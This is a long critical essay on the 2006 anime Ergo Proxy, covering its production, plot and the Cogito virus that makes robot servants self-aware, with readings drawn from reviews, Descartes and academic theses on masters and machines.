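# Ergo Proxy: the Cogito virus and robot self-awareness in Manglobe's anime

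## What is Ergo Proxy, and what happens in it?

*Ergo Proxy* is a Japanese animated science fiction series in 23 episodes, first broadcast in 2006. The story starts in Romdeau, a domed city on a ruined Earth, where people live alongside robot servants called AutoReivs. The Cogito virus, named after Descartes' "cogito, ergo sum" (I think, therefore I am), has begun to infect AutoReivs and make them self-aware. When citizens start dying, the authorities blame infected robots and send a young inspector to investigate. She finds that her city depends on a Proxy, one of the engineered, nearly immortal beings who founded the domed cities and sustain them.

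The studio Manglobe made the series, and the Japanese satellite channel WOWOW showed it from 25 February to 12 August 2006. Shūkō Murase directed, Dai Satō was chief writer, Naoyuki Onda designed the characters and Yoshihiro Ike composed the music. The American channel Fuse began showing an English-language version in June 2007.

### Production

Manglobe was a young company when it made *Ergo Proxy*. Shinichiro Kobayashi and Takashi Kochiyama had founded it in 2002, and it went bankrupt in 2015 (Pineda, 2015, *Manglobe Anime Studio Files for Bankruptcy*). Murase had worked for years as an animation director and character designer on the giant-robot franchise *Gundam* before he directed his first series, *Witch Hunter Robin*. Manga Mavericks traces his visual style to film noir. Satō had written for *Cowboy Bebop* and *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*. *Dai Sato* (Bridges and Chapman,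 2017), an interview with him, lists both among his many credits.

The studio came to Murase with only a title, an outline of the first three episodes and a design for Romdeau. It had a futuristic detective thriller in mind but let him develop the rest, and he took it in a more existentialist direction. Ganriki's *Ergo Proxy*, a long essay by the critic Serdar Yegulalp, credits Murase with the original idea. That is fair to how he developed the material, but the initial concept came from the studio.

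Murase worked with little interference. He explained that on a commercial network, the time slot brings restrictions, sponsors ask for changes that might produce a hit, and merchandising adds further demands. *Ergo Proxy* had to fill a slot on a pay channel and then sell on DVD, and he said with a laugh that there was "almost too much freedom". Manglobe and the distributor Geneon, including Geneon's American arm, funded the series, and Ganriki suspects that the American share was decisive. Distributors in those years were funding anime before it was made, in return for part of the rights. Yegulalp quotes the columnist Justin Sevakis, who doubts that any of those investments broke even.

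The premise changed a good deal during development. In an early description by Satō, which the blog Ergoparty (2007) reproduced, the heroes are a group of robots who catch the virus, become aware of their own existence and set off to search for themselves. They then have to decide whether the virus gave them an identity or whether they found one on the journey. The finished series keeps the journey, but only one of its three travellers is a robot. Murase and Satō first planned the immigrant Vincent Law as the lead and the inspector Re-l Mayer as a supporting character, but Re-l began to take over the story, so they divided it between the two. Satō explained that he liked the title because it sounded cool. Murase had started from the idea that everyone has another self inside, which turns out to be literally true of Vincent.

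### The world of the series

Viewers learn this world's history late and out of order. Much of it comes in episode 15, when a Proxy who hosts a quiz show questions Vincent about it. According to the quiz answers listed in Star Crossed Anime's *Ergo Proxy Review*, the most important energy source in the twenty-first century was methane hydrate, a fuel extracted from underground. A string of explosions in the reserves killed 85% of the world's population and left the air poisonous. SF Encyclopedia's *Ergo Proxy* attributes the disaster to climate change instead, but the quiz answers point to the explosions.

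Some of the survivors left for space. They are known in the series as the Creators because, before leaving, they made beings to look after the Earth in their absence. Under the Proxy Project, they released 300 Proxies, who could survive in almost any conditions. Each Proxy founded a domed city and filled it with people. The Creators planned to return once the planet had recovered, and they did not intend to share it with the caretakers.

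A Proxy can pass for an ordinary man or woman. In its other form it is a tall, powerful creature with a face like a mask, and several characters in Romdeau who meet one take it for a monster. The city's scientists call its cells Amrita cells and regard them as indestructible, although certain guns and direct sunlight can kill a Proxy. Thick cloud has long covered the Earth, so sunlight hardly matters until the end of the story. A city cannot outlive its Proxy. The inhabitants do not bear children but come from artificial wombs, and The A.V. Club's *Revisiting sci-fi anime Ergo Proxy reveals more than edginess and pretension*, a 2026 retrospective for the twentieth anniversary, explains that the wombs stop working when the Proxy is gone.

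Romdeau produces its citizens to order and gives each one a purpose to live by, a *raison d'être* (French for "reason for being"). Government bureaus run security, health and information under the Regent, Donov Mayer, an old man attached to medical equipment who never speaks. Four AutoReivs in the shape of giant statues speak for him. They are named after the philosophers Derrida, Husserl and Berkeley and the psychoanalyst Lacan. In episode 1, as CHUD recounts, the head of security asks whether he may kill an escaped Proxy before more citizens die. The statues forbid it and add that the city can raise production if it runs short of citizens.

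Refugees from other domes rank below the citizens. They wear a work uniform and do whatever job the city assigns them until it judges them fit to become "fellow citizens". AutoReivs rank below the refugees, and there are two main kinds. An Entourage looks like a machine and attends one person, usually someone with an important post. A Companion looks human and keeps people company, in some households as a substitute for a child. Other models are used for combat and entertainment. An AutoReiv's personality and manner of speech come from its Turing program, which the owner can switch off with a spoken command. Re-l does this to her Entourage, Iggy, during a car journey in the first episode, and his chatty, slightly camp manner gives way to a flat, machine-like voice.

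### Romdeau

Re-l Mayer, the Regent's nineteen-year-old granddaughter, is an inspector in the Citizen Intelligence Bureau. She is clever, rude and bored with a city where nothing changes. As the series opens, she and Iggy are investigating a rise in Cogito infections and several brutal murders. On the same day, a Proxy named Monad breaks out of the laboratory where the physician Daedalus Yumeno has been keeping it asleep for study. Romdeau took Monad from Mosk, another domed city.

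The public story is that infected robots are murdering people, but Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 01* attributes the worst killings, 42 deaths in one night, to Monad. The robots are therefore largely not responsible for the crime that gives them their reputation at the start of the series, and the few officials who know about the Proxy have strong reason to keep quiet. Infected AutoReivs do turn violent, and one attacks Re-l in an abandoned building shortly after Monad does the same.

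That night Re-l finds the word "awakening" on her bathroom mirror, and a second, larger Proxy breaks into her apartment. It touches her lips and weeps, but doesn't hurt her. Monad bursts in, the two creatures fight, and Re-l faints. By the next day someone has erased Iggy's memory of the events. Nobody believes her account, and her superiors take her off the case.

Vincent Law is an immigrant from Mosk whose job is to dispose of infected AutoReivs. He is timid and painfully eager to become a fellow citizen. On a routine call, he visits the home of Raul Creed, the new head of the Security Bureau, to check a Companion named Pino. She has the body of a small girl and has served Creed and his wife as a daughter, but the city has now granted them a real baby and they no longer need her. Soon afterwards Pino catches the virus and runs away. A Proxy has chased Vincent through the city, and he finds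 that the authorities are after him too. In episode 3 he arrives at work to find his supervising AutoReiv shot and beheaded, and a colleague opens fire on him.

Pino attaches herself to Vincent and leads the way through the tunnels under the city. According to Ergo Proxy Wiki's *Leap into the Void (Mazecity)*, he recognises her route as the one that other infected AutoReivs had taken before he destroyed them. Re-l catches up with the pair at a hatch in the dome wall, with Creed's men close behind. Pino opens the hatch, and the escaping air drags Vincent to the edge. He hangs there for a while, then lets go.

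Outside Romdeau, Vincent and Pino find shelter with a small commune that lives on the city's rubbish. Re-l follows in a protective suit to bring him back. Creed's drones then attack the commune, the suit tears, and she returns to Romdeau seriously ill. While she recovers, Daedalus tells her that human survival depends on the Proxies. The administration tries to have her killed, and Daedalus fills in a death certificate for her. Officially dead, she leaves the city with Iggy to find Vincent. He is already travelling to Mosk with Pino in the Rabbit, a wind-powered ship, and hopes to recover his lost memories there. The commune survivors who set out with them have all died.

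### The journey to Mosk

A little before the halfway mark, according to Ganriki, the series changes from a detective story about a city of robots to a story about three people crossing a surreal landscape. The change lost Ganriki's reviewer on his first viewing. The Cogito virus, which drove almost everything in the opening, drops into the background. The A.V. Club notes that the closing song, Radiohead's "Paranoid Android", becomes an odd fit as the plot moves away from rebellious machines.

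Most of the stops on the way are domes, where Vincent learns mainly about himself. At Halos, in episode 8, the last human soldiers are defending their artificial womb against an army of AutoReivs. Vincent changes into a Proxy and kills the city's Proxy, Senex. Her lover Kazkis, the Proxy who sent the robot army, nurses Vincent back to health, then fights him and forces him to face the truth that he is Ergo Proxy, the Proxy of Death. Vincent was the one who wept in Re-l's apartment. He tells her this when she catches up with him, but she refuses to believe it.

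Re-l stays with Vincent anyway. Iggy, who has caught the Cogito virus, comes to blame Vincent for taking her away. He abducts her, then dies saving her life in episode 13. This is the only time in the middle of the series that the infection returns to the centre of the plot.

After this the episodes become more self-contained. In one, Vincent faces a quiz-show host who has already killed 24 other Proxies with his game. The contestant must score a million points in thirty minutes or die, and if the contestant succeeds, the host dies instead. Vincent wins. In episode 16 the wind drops, and the three of them spend the whole episode waiting and getting on each other's nerves. In episode 19 Pino visits Smile Land, an amusement park whose Proxy begs her to keep Vincent away. He says that if he and Vincent meet they will have to fight, and that he will lose and everyone in his city will die with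 him. Pino persuades Vincent to go around the park. This comic episode shows more plainly than any of the grim ones how a city depends on its Proxy.

Vincent and his companions reach Mosk in episode 18 and find it in rubble. His pendant unlocks a sealed room containing an AutoReiv to which he had once entrusted his memories. It barely functions, and after it says its last word, "Romdeau", they head back to that city.

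### The return

The final three episodes return to the robots. Cogito infection has spread through Romdeau, the city is in chaos, and Creed, who no longer believes in the order he used to enforce, urges the citizens to hunt down and destroy every AutoReiv. Re-l walks through the wreckage looking for Vincent and keeps seeing a man with his face. In the Regent's chamber, she finds this man strangling her grandfather. Star Crossed Anime took him for Vincent in another mood and told the two apart only an episode later, a confusion the script seems to intend.

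He is Proxy One, the first of the Proxies and the true founder of Romdeau. He had worked out what the Creators planned for those they left behind. Drunken Anime Blog's *ergo proxy balancing act* (2021) recounts that he made a copy of himself, Ergo Proxy, to take revenge on them when they returned. Ergo lost faith in the task, persuaded Monad, whom he loved, to help him become human, and became Vincent Law, who knew nothing of this.

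By this point, Re-l's own origin is also in question. According to The A.V. Club, the Regent had her created to draw Ergo Proxy back to the city. The Ergo Proxy Wiki's notes on episode 3 call her a clone of Monad, while SF Encyclopedia says only that she appears to be one. The second Re-l's origin is less doubtful. She is a winged copy that Daedalus has grown with Monad's cells to replace the original, who left him.

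Most of the remaining characters die or leave as the city collapses. Creed goes home and finds drawings that Pino made on a visit, including one of the two of them together with balloons. He goes out to look for her and dies on a shard of glass in the street. Monad takes over the body of the winged copy, which abandons Daedalus, and falling masonry crushes him. Monad asks Vincent to leave with her. They rise together through the clouds, but he turns back, and she goes on alone into the light. Vincent defeats Proxy One, and the two selves he has carried since Mosk, the man and the Proxy, become one. The sky is clearing, and he survives the sunlight that should kill him.

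Pino, whom Creed's Entourage Kristeva has found and looked after, comes back for Re-l in the Rabbit. Re-l, hanging from a broken walkway above thick fog, can hear Pino calling but cannot see the ship. She says "I believe" and lets go. As the survivors leave the ruins, the Creators' spaceships appear overhead. At the start of episode 1, a man with a pendant, standing under a blue sky, has already said what Ergo Proxy exists to do to them: "we simply have to punish them". The series ends before Ergo Proxy decides whether to do it.

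## What does the Cogito virus do to a robot?

The Cogito virus gives real feelings to a robot that had only behaved as though it had them. An infected AutoReiv no longer has to obey, but it keeps its memories, and in the cases the series follows closely, it still cares about the job its makers gave it. That job, and what has become of it, explain much of what infected robots do, including some of the violence.

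### Before and after infection

An ordinary AutoReiv has programming for its role, such as guarding an official or acting as somebody's child, and a Turing program that gives it a personality its owner can customise. The name comes from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can pass by imitating a person well enough, so passing doesn't show whether it experiences anything.

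Before his infection, Iggy is a good imitation of this kind. He fusses over Re-l almost like a mother, and in the Japanese version his voice is polite and warm, but Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 13* (2022) says he had no actual feelings at this stage. Re-l treats his personality as a convenience and switches it off with a command, as Pino's adoptive mother does with the girl's.

The virus passes from one AutoReiv to another. An Anime News Network review of the early episodes describes the onset as sudden and counts human emotion among the effects. In *Ergo Proxy: Purpose in the Apocalypse*, an essay for the same website, Matthew Roe (2021) argues that the virus leaves the original programming in place. The personality grows until it takes up the robot's "whole being", and the old duty becomes part of that personality. The robot now wants for itself the task that somebody else assigned,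 and this task becomes the basis of its own *raison d'être*.

Roe adds that disillusionment quickly follows and causes an existential crisis, but he doesn't say much about why. Judging from Iggy's story, one reason may be that a robot that has started to care about serving someone also starts to notice how that person treats it.

### Iggy

Accounts differ on when Iggy caught the virus. Daly's (2019) master's thesis on humans and machines in anime, *Everything feels like the future but us*, places the infection in episode 13. According to Roe, Iggy reveals in that episode that he has had the virus since before he and Re-l left Romdeau. Yegulalp also writes that he hid it from her until he no longer could. The earlier date is more convincing because it rests on Iggy's own admission. The infection is first revealed in episode 13, which may be all that Daly means.

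It is less clear how Iggy caught the virus. He had at least one chance in episode 7, when infected AutoReivs attack him, Re-l and Daedalus shortly before the departure. According to some plot summaries, he caught a weaponized strain. That would fit the attack, but neither Roe nor Anime Rants mentions such a strain.

If the earlier date is right, Iggy carried the virus for several episodes without turning on anyone, and he went on looking after Re-l, who noticed nothing. The crisis comes at the end of episode 12, when Re-l, who has just shot a wandering Proxy, orders Iggy to take the body back to Romdeau while she travels on with Vincent.

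Iggy obeys at first, but a blizzard and his own thoughts stop him. Without Re-l, he feels he has lost his purpose. The dead Proxy's AutoReiv has followed the ship and breaks into it. Iggy sees that the Proxy was the AutoReiv's master and hands over the body. He wonders aloud what is important to him, decides Vincent has taken Re-l from him, and sets off to kill Vincent.

Iggy finds Re-l alone, punches her unconscious and shuts her in the casket meant for the Proxy's body. When she wakes, he pours out insults in rougher, more masculine Japanese than he has used before. But when she asks what he will do with her, he says that nothing will change, and that he will keep protecting her and take her home. He still follows his old duty to protect her, but now imprisons her to fulfil it because her own wishes stand in the way.

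Iggy then goes after Vincent with the gun that can kill a Proxy, and predicts that Vincent will kill Re-l. Vincent disarms him before he can aim. Iggy, now worried about Re-l, hurries back and finds the dead Proxy's AutoReiv attacking her to avenge its master. When it tries to blow itself up along with her, Iggy shields her, and the explosion tears his body apart. Re-l holds his head as he alternately rages at her and begs her not to hate him, and then she kills him to end his suffering.

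Viewers have argued over which of these was the true Iggy. Anime Rants argues that both were. One part of him loved Re-l and was hurt that she ignored his feelings, while the other resented having to serve someone like her. They agreed only that she must be protected. This reading seems right and fits Roe's account well, since a duty that has fused with Iggy's personality can be both what he most wants and what he most resents.

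Whether Iggy's love was genuine is harder to settle. Yegulalp asks whether the devotion might be left over from the years when Re-l was, in effect, his god. Anime Rants has no doubt that it came from the heart, reasoning that if only programming had made him love her, he would have stopped looking after her once he was infected. This reasoning holds only if the virus wipes out the programming. If Roe is right that it doesn't, Iggy's continued care doesn't show where the love came from.

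It may not matter much where Iggy's devotion came from. It began as an instruction, but by the end he reflects on it, suffers from it and acts on it at the cost of his life, without being ordered to. People do not choose the origins of their attachments either. In Roe's reading, this is the moment when Re-l comes to see Iggy as someone rather than as a tool. At his grave she cries and regrets that she never saw what he was going through.

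### Pino

Pino's duty was to be a child, and infection makes her better at it. The Ergo Proxy Wiki recounts that while Vincent flees for his life beneath the city, she follows him asking metaphysical questions, then takes his phone and answers Re-l's call. Yegulalp describes her as "pesky, inquisitive, willful" and constantly playing a toy melodica, which irritates the adults around her. She treats Vincent as a father or a big brother. Roe's account would lead us to expect this, since her role as a daughter and her childlike personality have merged into something close to an actual child.

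That account doesn't easily explain why Pino escapes by the same route as earlier infected AutoReivs. They had served in various roles, so it is hard to see how their separate duties would lead them to the same destination. Perhaps the virus also creates an urge to leave, or perhaps the sealed dome has few exits.

Pino has to learn her emotions gradually. She learns what "sad" means by watching the people of the commune outside Romdeau, where she also loses a friend, a boy named Timothy. By the time she puts flowers on Iggy's grave, she can say that death is sad. Re-l starts to blame the virus, then stops herself and asks whether Pino is unhappier now that she understands. Pino replies that she is probably happier, though she doesn't know why, and goes to put flowers on the other robot's grave.

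Daly uses scenes like this to argue that the virus, though named after a sentence about thinking, transmits affect as well as consciousness. By affect he means the link between what someone feels and what they show, together with the ability to read the same signs in others. He takes the idea from the scholar Sharalyn Orbaugh, who treats affect as a mark of being human that could outlast the human body. An Entourage's face has no features except its glowing eyes, and Daly says its programming prevents it from expressing emotion. In his view, the virus removes that barrier and spreads among robots much as feelings spread among people in a room.

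He contrasts this with how Romdeau treats its citizens. Their Entourages monitor their heart rates and tell them to calm down when they become agitated. Immigrants must fully control their emotions before they can hope for citizenship. When Re-l gets angry during her recovery, the doctors call her hysterical. The robots are acquiring what the city trains out of people, which may help explain why its officials regard the infection as a sickness and never consider that it might be an improvement.

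The comparison with Romdeau's citizens is the strongest part of the argument, but the one between infection and emotional contagion works less well. Pino already has the virus when she meets the commune, and she still has to learn sadness from humans. The virus seems to provide the capacity to feel, while particular feelings come from company and experience. An Entourage also doesn't need a face to show emotion, since Iggy does it with his voice alone.

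### Kristeva, and why some robots kill

Kristeva, Raul Creed's Entourage, serves him loyally as he loses his sanity and the city falls apart. The final episodes suggest but do not confirm that she has caught the virus. She keeps following Creed's order to look after Pino after he dies, and she does not become violent or run away.

Yegulalp notes that some infected robots flee the city and only a few have killed citizens. The virus therefore cannot automatically make robots violent, and Iggy's long period of concealment also suggests this.

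The Ergo Proxy Wiki connects the difference to purpose. Iggy becomes extremely aggressive when he can no longer take care of Re-l, and other characters also do badly when they lose their *raison d'être*. Daedalus, who is human, deteriorates when he loses his research and his ability to protect Re-l. If he and Iggy break down for the same reason, the virus exposes robots to a kind of despair rather than giving them a special tendency to murder. Romdeau's people already risk the same despair because the city builds each of them around a single role.

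But Pino also loses her purpose when the city grants the Creeds a real baby. She seems to be protected because another person can give her a new one. A child can attach herself to a new adult, and Pino does so within a day or so. Her drawing of herself and Creed suggests that she holds nothing against him. Kristeva has someone new to care for almost as soon as her master is gone. Iggy, by contrast, had a duty to one particular woman, who had dismissed him, and he could blame a man for it. The AutoReiv that attacks Re-l in the same episode is in a similar position, since its master is dead and his killer is within reach, although it is not clear that this robot is infected.

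This explanation rests on very few cases, and one of those infections is only implied. It also covers only robots whose histories are known. The infected AutoReiv that attacks Re-l in the first episode has no backstory to show what it had lost. The ones that attack her in episode 7 are part of the administration's attempt to have her killed, so their violence serves somebody else's purpose. Fear could explain some of the other violence, since Romdeau routinely destroys infected robots and a newly self-aware robot has reason to resist being destroyed. Creed dies because an infected AutoReiv knocks him over, and by then he has called for them all to be destroyed.

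### What Descartes' argument proves, and to whom

The French philosopher René Descartes looked for something he could not doubt. He set aside everything he had learned through his senses, because the senses can mislead. He could even suppose that he had no body, but not that he didn't exist while he was doubting, since doubting is a form of thinking and someone has to be doing it. Roe quotes the poet Antoine-Léonard Thomas's compact version of the argument from 1765: "Since I doubt, I think; since I think, I exist."

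The argument works only for the person doing the thinking. Iggy could use it to satisfy himself that he exists, but Re-l could not use it to satisfy herself that Iggy has a mind, because she would have to assume that he thinks, which is what she does not know. Descartes was aware of this limit. In the *Meditations* (1641), he remarks that when he sees people crossing the street, he actually sees only hats and coats, which might have machines underneath. He judges that they are men, but without the certainty he has about himself.

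In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that people can be told apart from machines by conversation, because a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. This test is useless in Romdeau because the Turing program lets every AutoReiv converse well, whether or not it has caught the virus.

One can infer from the argument and from what the series shows that Romdeau's officials can never be certain about a robot in the way the robot is certain about itself. They have to go by its behaviour, which in Iggy's case is misleading. Before infection he seems to care about Re-l but feels nothing, and afterwards he seems unchanged although he has begun to feel a great deal. The city sends workers such as Vincent to inspect suspect AutoReivs, but even if an inspection finds the virus, officials still have to infer that the robot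 now thinks and feels.

Judging infection by behaviour would also distort the officials' view of the danger, because they would mostly find infected robots that had rebelled. They might reasonably conclude that infection makes robots rebel. They would notice a robot that attacks somebody or tries to escape, but not one that quietly keeps working. Iggy went undetected beside an inspector who had been investigating Cogito infections, and Kristeva, if she is infected, works for a former head of security.

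Viewers get closer to Iggy's inner experience than Romdeau's investigators do, because they see him in the stranded ship before he confronts anyone, brooding over a loss when he has no need to perform for a human audience.

### The virus or the journey

In his early description of the project, Satō asked whether the robots got their identity from the virus or from their travels. He meant the question to stand for the debate over whether people become who they are through their environment or through something inherent in them.

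The finished series explores this question mainly through Pino, whose story suggests that both the virus and the journey matter. She needs the virus to feel anything, but she learns what grief is through the commune, Timothy and Iggy's death. Iggy complicates the choice that Satō offered, because what matters most to him is an instruction he had before both the virus and the journey. Roe concludes that nobody chooses who they are born as, but that someone whose first purpose is gone will look for another. This fits both Pino and Iggy, though Iggy dies before he can find a new purpose.

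Satō also said that the travelling robots would have philosophers' names, and mentioned Derrida, Lacan and Husserl. In the series, those names went to the Regent's statues, which never leave his chamber. Kristeva, who shares her name with the philosopher and psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva, is closer to the original idea, but her infection gets very little screen time. Satō may have regretted some of this. He told Bridges and Chapman in 2017 that the project had moved a little too fast and that the team had many ideas they couldn't fit in. He added that the wish for something like a darker American superhero had shaped most of the final work. The robots' search for themselves may have been among the dropped ideas, but this is only a guess because he did not say what they were.

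Murase has said that Descartes' phrase "I think, therefore I am" inspired the title, but the phrase is an awkward fit with his starting point, that everyone has a second self inside them. A thinker can use Descartes' argument to establish that he exists, but not who he is or whether he shares his mind with another self. Vincent can be as certain of his own existence as Descartes was, yet he doesn't know for the first eight episodes that he is Ergo Proxy.

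## Who controls the robots, and does the virus free them?

An AutoReiv's owner can silence its personality with a spoken command, but Romdeau's government can also watch citizens through its eyes. The series establishes this for Iggy and Kristeva, and Daly extends this claim to every AutoReiv in the city. He compares the result to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard could be watching any inmate at any time, and points out that the word Entourage comes from a French verb meaning "to surround".

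Creed seems to know this. In episode 17 he has turned against the administration and is on the run when he shoots an Entourage that has followed him. Kuroda (2012), in *Science, Science Fiction and Speculation*, quotes him then telling the Regent that it is too late and that he is no longer a good citizen. He is probably talking to the Regent through the robot.

### Control in Romdeau

The city sends immigrants such as Vincent to destroy infected machines. The work is dangerous, and Daly remarks that an immigrant's death would be no loss to the rulers. In the first episode, a woman whose AutoReiv Vincent is checking calls him a "filthy Immigrant", and when he objects, she asks how an immigrant could fail to listen to her. Daly thinks she sounds as if she were talking to a faulty robot. Immigrants are promised citizenship as a reward, but none in the series receives it.

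Citizens live better, but the city controls them too. It makes them from a stock of genetic information and decides who may have a child. Electronic billboards display instructions to "make waste". According to the Ergo Proxy Wiki, the Regent deals harshly with anyone who fails in an assigned purpose. In episode 6, when asked about his erratic behaviour, Creed says that his emotions are being controlled. In episode 7, Re-l is horrified to see the artificial womb, though she says she already knew that people were made on the same production lines as AutoReivs.

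It is hard to say who is in charge. Citizens obey the bureaus, the bureaus obey the Regent and his statues, the city depends on a Proxy, and the Proxies work for Creators who left long ago. Four of the five rulers in the Regent's chamber are AutoReivs. According to TV Tropes, when Creed goes rogue, the administration gives his job to his AutoReiv, Kristeva, who goes back to serving him only after he is reinstated. A robot can therefore have a good deal of power over people in Romdeau, as long as it uses that power for the city.

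The administration also uses infected robots in the attempt on Re-l's life in episode 7. Creed looks responsible until episode 10 reveals who gave the order. It is unclear how anyone could direct machines that, in Yegulalp's description, ignore orders. Perhaps someone only had to release them in the right place. Either way, they would have been convenient to blame, because the public already believed that infected robots murder people.

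When Iggy starts to act on his own judgement, Re-l says that if Cogito has caused this, the change is equal to death. Kuroda observes that she is treating obedience as the sign of life, counting Iggy as alive for as long as he responds to her wishes. The wandering Proxy's AutoReiv, by contrast, continues to serve its master after he has died.

Until episode 21, the city removes infected robots one by one and keeps the others working. Then the infection spreads out of control, and Creed urges the crowd to destroy all AutoReivs, infected or not. Wrath of Hobo's *Ergo Proxy (2006)*, an episode guide, says that Vincent incites the crowd. This looks like a mistake, because the same guide describes Creed as overcome with regret in the next episode.

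### The Creators' plan

According to The A.V. Club, the Creators deliberately gave both groups of caretakers, the Proxies and the people in the domes, a flaw that would remove them once their work was done. When the sky cleared, sunlight would kill the Proxies. The people are sterile and depend on wombs that need a Proxy, so they would die out afterward.

Daly, citing episode 7, attributes the sterility to an accident early in the Proxy Project. Drunken Anime Blog says Proxy One discovered that the Creators had intended it from the start. People in Romdeau may only believe it was an accident, since episode 7 comes long before anyone there learns the truth.

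A signal called the Pulse of Awakening starts the last stage. The first episode shares its name, and Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 15* (2022) infers that the Pulse has begun by then and that the Creators must be on their way. A quiz answer in episode 15 states that a restored humanity has no use for Proxies. TV Tropes says the Pulse also compels Proxies to fight whenever they meet. Senex and Kazkis could live together as lovers before it began, but afterwards they had to retreat to separate towers.

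Creed works out part of this himself. In episode 17 he tells the Regent that they may always have been prisoners rather than citizens, because the world outside is recovering but is still deadly to them. In the same episode Re-l and Vincent find creatures that live in a cave full of poisonous gas and die in clean air. Kuroda compares them to the early microbes for which oxygen was a poison. The comparison also fits the Proxies, since a healthy planet would kill them even though they had made it healthy.

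### What the virus was for

Writers who cover the whole series agree that the Creators designed the virus, but they disagree about why. Before the finale, viewers could easily take it for an accident. Writing about episode 15, Anime Rants called it something humanity had not planned for.

According to Daly, the Cogito virus was a contingency plan. If the Creators could never return, infected AutoReivs would become vessels for human souls and carry on the project of humanity. Drunken Anime Blog gives a similar explanation, that some semblance of humanity would survive in machines even if all organic life failed. The A.V. Club takes a darker view, that the infected robots were an extra measure to kill any stragglers after the Proxies and the people had died out.

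The timing favours The A.V. Club's reading, since a plan for the Creators' failure to return should not take effect just as they are returning. But the Creators may have had no way to delay it. SF Encyclopedia sets the story in the year 7207, about five thousand years after the disaster, and nobody planning that far ahead could know which arrangements would still be needed. TV Tropes similarly argues that the virus was a backup that misfired because the planners never considered what would happen if Proxies, people and awakened robots were all still around at once. It also suggests that Proxies can infect AutoReivs, since one in the first episode falls ill just after Monad has been near it, and Pino falls ill after Vincent touches her. If that is right, the waking Proxies could have started the outbreak.

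The robots' behaviour doesn't fit well with The A.V. Club's account. It is odd to give a weapon feelings and a will of its own, and Iggy used his to save a human. According to TV Tropes, awakened robots attack people to meet the conditions of the original backup plan, but Iggy became violent out of jealousy and hurt.

Neither side's evidence from episode 23 settles the matter. Daly cites the episode as evidence for the contingency plan, but the dialogue he quotes is not about the plan. After walking down a corridor full of dead AutoReivs, Pino asks Kristeva why she is different from the others. Kristeva tells her that she isn't, and that with Cogito she is following her own will. She also mentions Pino's "fledgling self". The A.V. Club quotes no line about the virus. Kristeva's answer is hard to reconcile with one part of Daly's account, because a robot with a new self is not obviously a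 vessel for somebody else's soul.

No line in the series settles which account is right. The backup plan seems more likely, though this is a guess, because a virus that creates minds makes more sense as a way to produce successors than executioners.

Whichever account is right, the robots' awakening can be real even if it was planned. Re-l and Vincent also owe their existence to someone else's plan, and they think for themselves. What the robots do with their minds matters more than why they received them. Iggy and Pino become attached to particular people, rather than clearing the Earth for the Creators or replacing a vanished humanity. The virus frees the robots from having to obey, but it doesn't protect them from those who want obedience, and most of the AutoReivs it wakes in Romdeau are dead within days.

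### Flawed creators

SF Encyclopedia names Gnosticism as an influence on the plot but doesn't develop the point. Many Gnostic groups of the first centuries AD taught that a lesser, ignorant god made the material world, that a spark from the true God above him lies asleep in human beings, and that knowledge can wake it.

The Proxies fit the role of Gnostic lesser gods. They created the people of their cities, and SF Encyclopedia describes them asking whether they are gods and whether their creations disappoint them because those creations reflect their makers' flaws. Such doubts drove some Proxies mad, and others deserted their cities. Monad's name also suits the comparison, since some Gnostic texts call the highest God the Monad, although the philosopher Leibniz used the word too.

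The virus would then be the awakening, and the Creators, who rank above the Proxies, did send it. But the Creators had ruined one world and meant to kill everyone who repaired it. If the writers had Gnosticism in mind, they kept its hierarchy but left out the good God at the top.

Kuroda also places the series closer to religion than to science. The quiz show quickly gives the science fiction background as a list of answers, which Kuroda takes as a sign that the writers are mainly interested in something else. Kuroda compares the series to Neoplatonism, a philosophy in which divided things seek to return to a single source. The AutoReiv that guards Vincent's memories in Mosk expresses a similar idea, that what has separated must become one.

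### Masters and slaves

Daly's thesis covers four anime series of the early 2000s in which people control humanlike machines. He defines masters as those with absolute physical and social power over other bodies, and slaves as the bodies they dominate. The hierarchy survives in three of the series. *Ergo Proxy* interests him because he thinks it sets up the same hierarchy and then destroys it.

Daly argues that the citizens of Romdeau believe they are human in a traditional sense, separate from machines and in command of them, even though the city manufactures them, programs their purposes and flattens their emotions. To feel human, they need something to be different from. Daly draws on Julia Kristeva's idea of the abject, which covers things such as corpses and refuse that people push away because they blur the boundary between the self and everything else. Romdeau pushes away immigrants,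 AutoReivs and the exiles who live on its rubbish. Daly also draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's essay "The Greek State", which holds that Greek culture depended on slaves whose labour left a minority free to create, but he argues that Romdeau's citizens keep slaves to convince themselves that they are human.

The hierarchy is clear in the episodes, but the motive for it is conjecture. The Creators supplied the robots along with everything else, so the citizens did not invent the arrangement. Re-l switches off Iggy's personality because he annoys her, and there is little sign that she needs to prove anything by it. Her shock in the womb room is better evidence for the anxiety Daly describes, though it is one scene.

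Daly also uses names to support the comparison with slavery. He derives "AutoReiv" from "automated slave", though he concedes that nothing in the series confirms this. The Japanese form, *ōtorēbu*, gives the derivation some support, because "slave" is written *surēbu* in Japanese. But *rēbu* could also represent the French *rêve*, "dream", and the writers were fond of French. Daly then splits "Romdo", the spelling he uses, into "Rome" and "dome", and reasons that a city modelled on Rome would have imported slavery too. The spellings are weak evidence for these readings, and the comparison with slavery doesn't need them.

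Daly argues that the virus breaks down the hierarchy by giving robots the feelings that supposedly set people apart. He describes the result with a distinction from the film scholar Vivian Sobchack. A society can accept outsiders by declaring that they are really like its own members, which preserves its model of humanity, or it can give up the idea that there is an original model. Romdeau offers its immigrants the first kind of acceptance, and Daly believes the survivors reach the second.

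Daly finds support in the lines shown on screen before the first shot of the series. They come from a poem Michelangelo wrote in the voice of his statue *Night*, answering another poet who had praised the figure as so lifelike that she would speak if someone woke her. She replies that she is glad to be stone while "agony and shame last", and asks not to be woken. Daly reads this as a refusal to become human on other people's terms. The lines can also be read more simply as a warning that waking may hurt, which fits a story about robots that learn to feel.

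### The dome as a bubble

Daly connects all this to Japan's economy. Speculation in the 1980s drove up share and land prices until the bubble burst in 1990. Before the crash, large companies had offered many men a job for life, which also gave them an identity. Afterwards, a growing number of young people had only insecure, part-time work. Meanwhile, the robotics industry prospered, and by 2006 Japan had more than half of the world's million industrial robots. Daly sees Romdeau as a recreation of the bubble years. Its dome looks like a bubble, its citizens are under constant pressure to consume, and they all become immigrants when the dome breaks.

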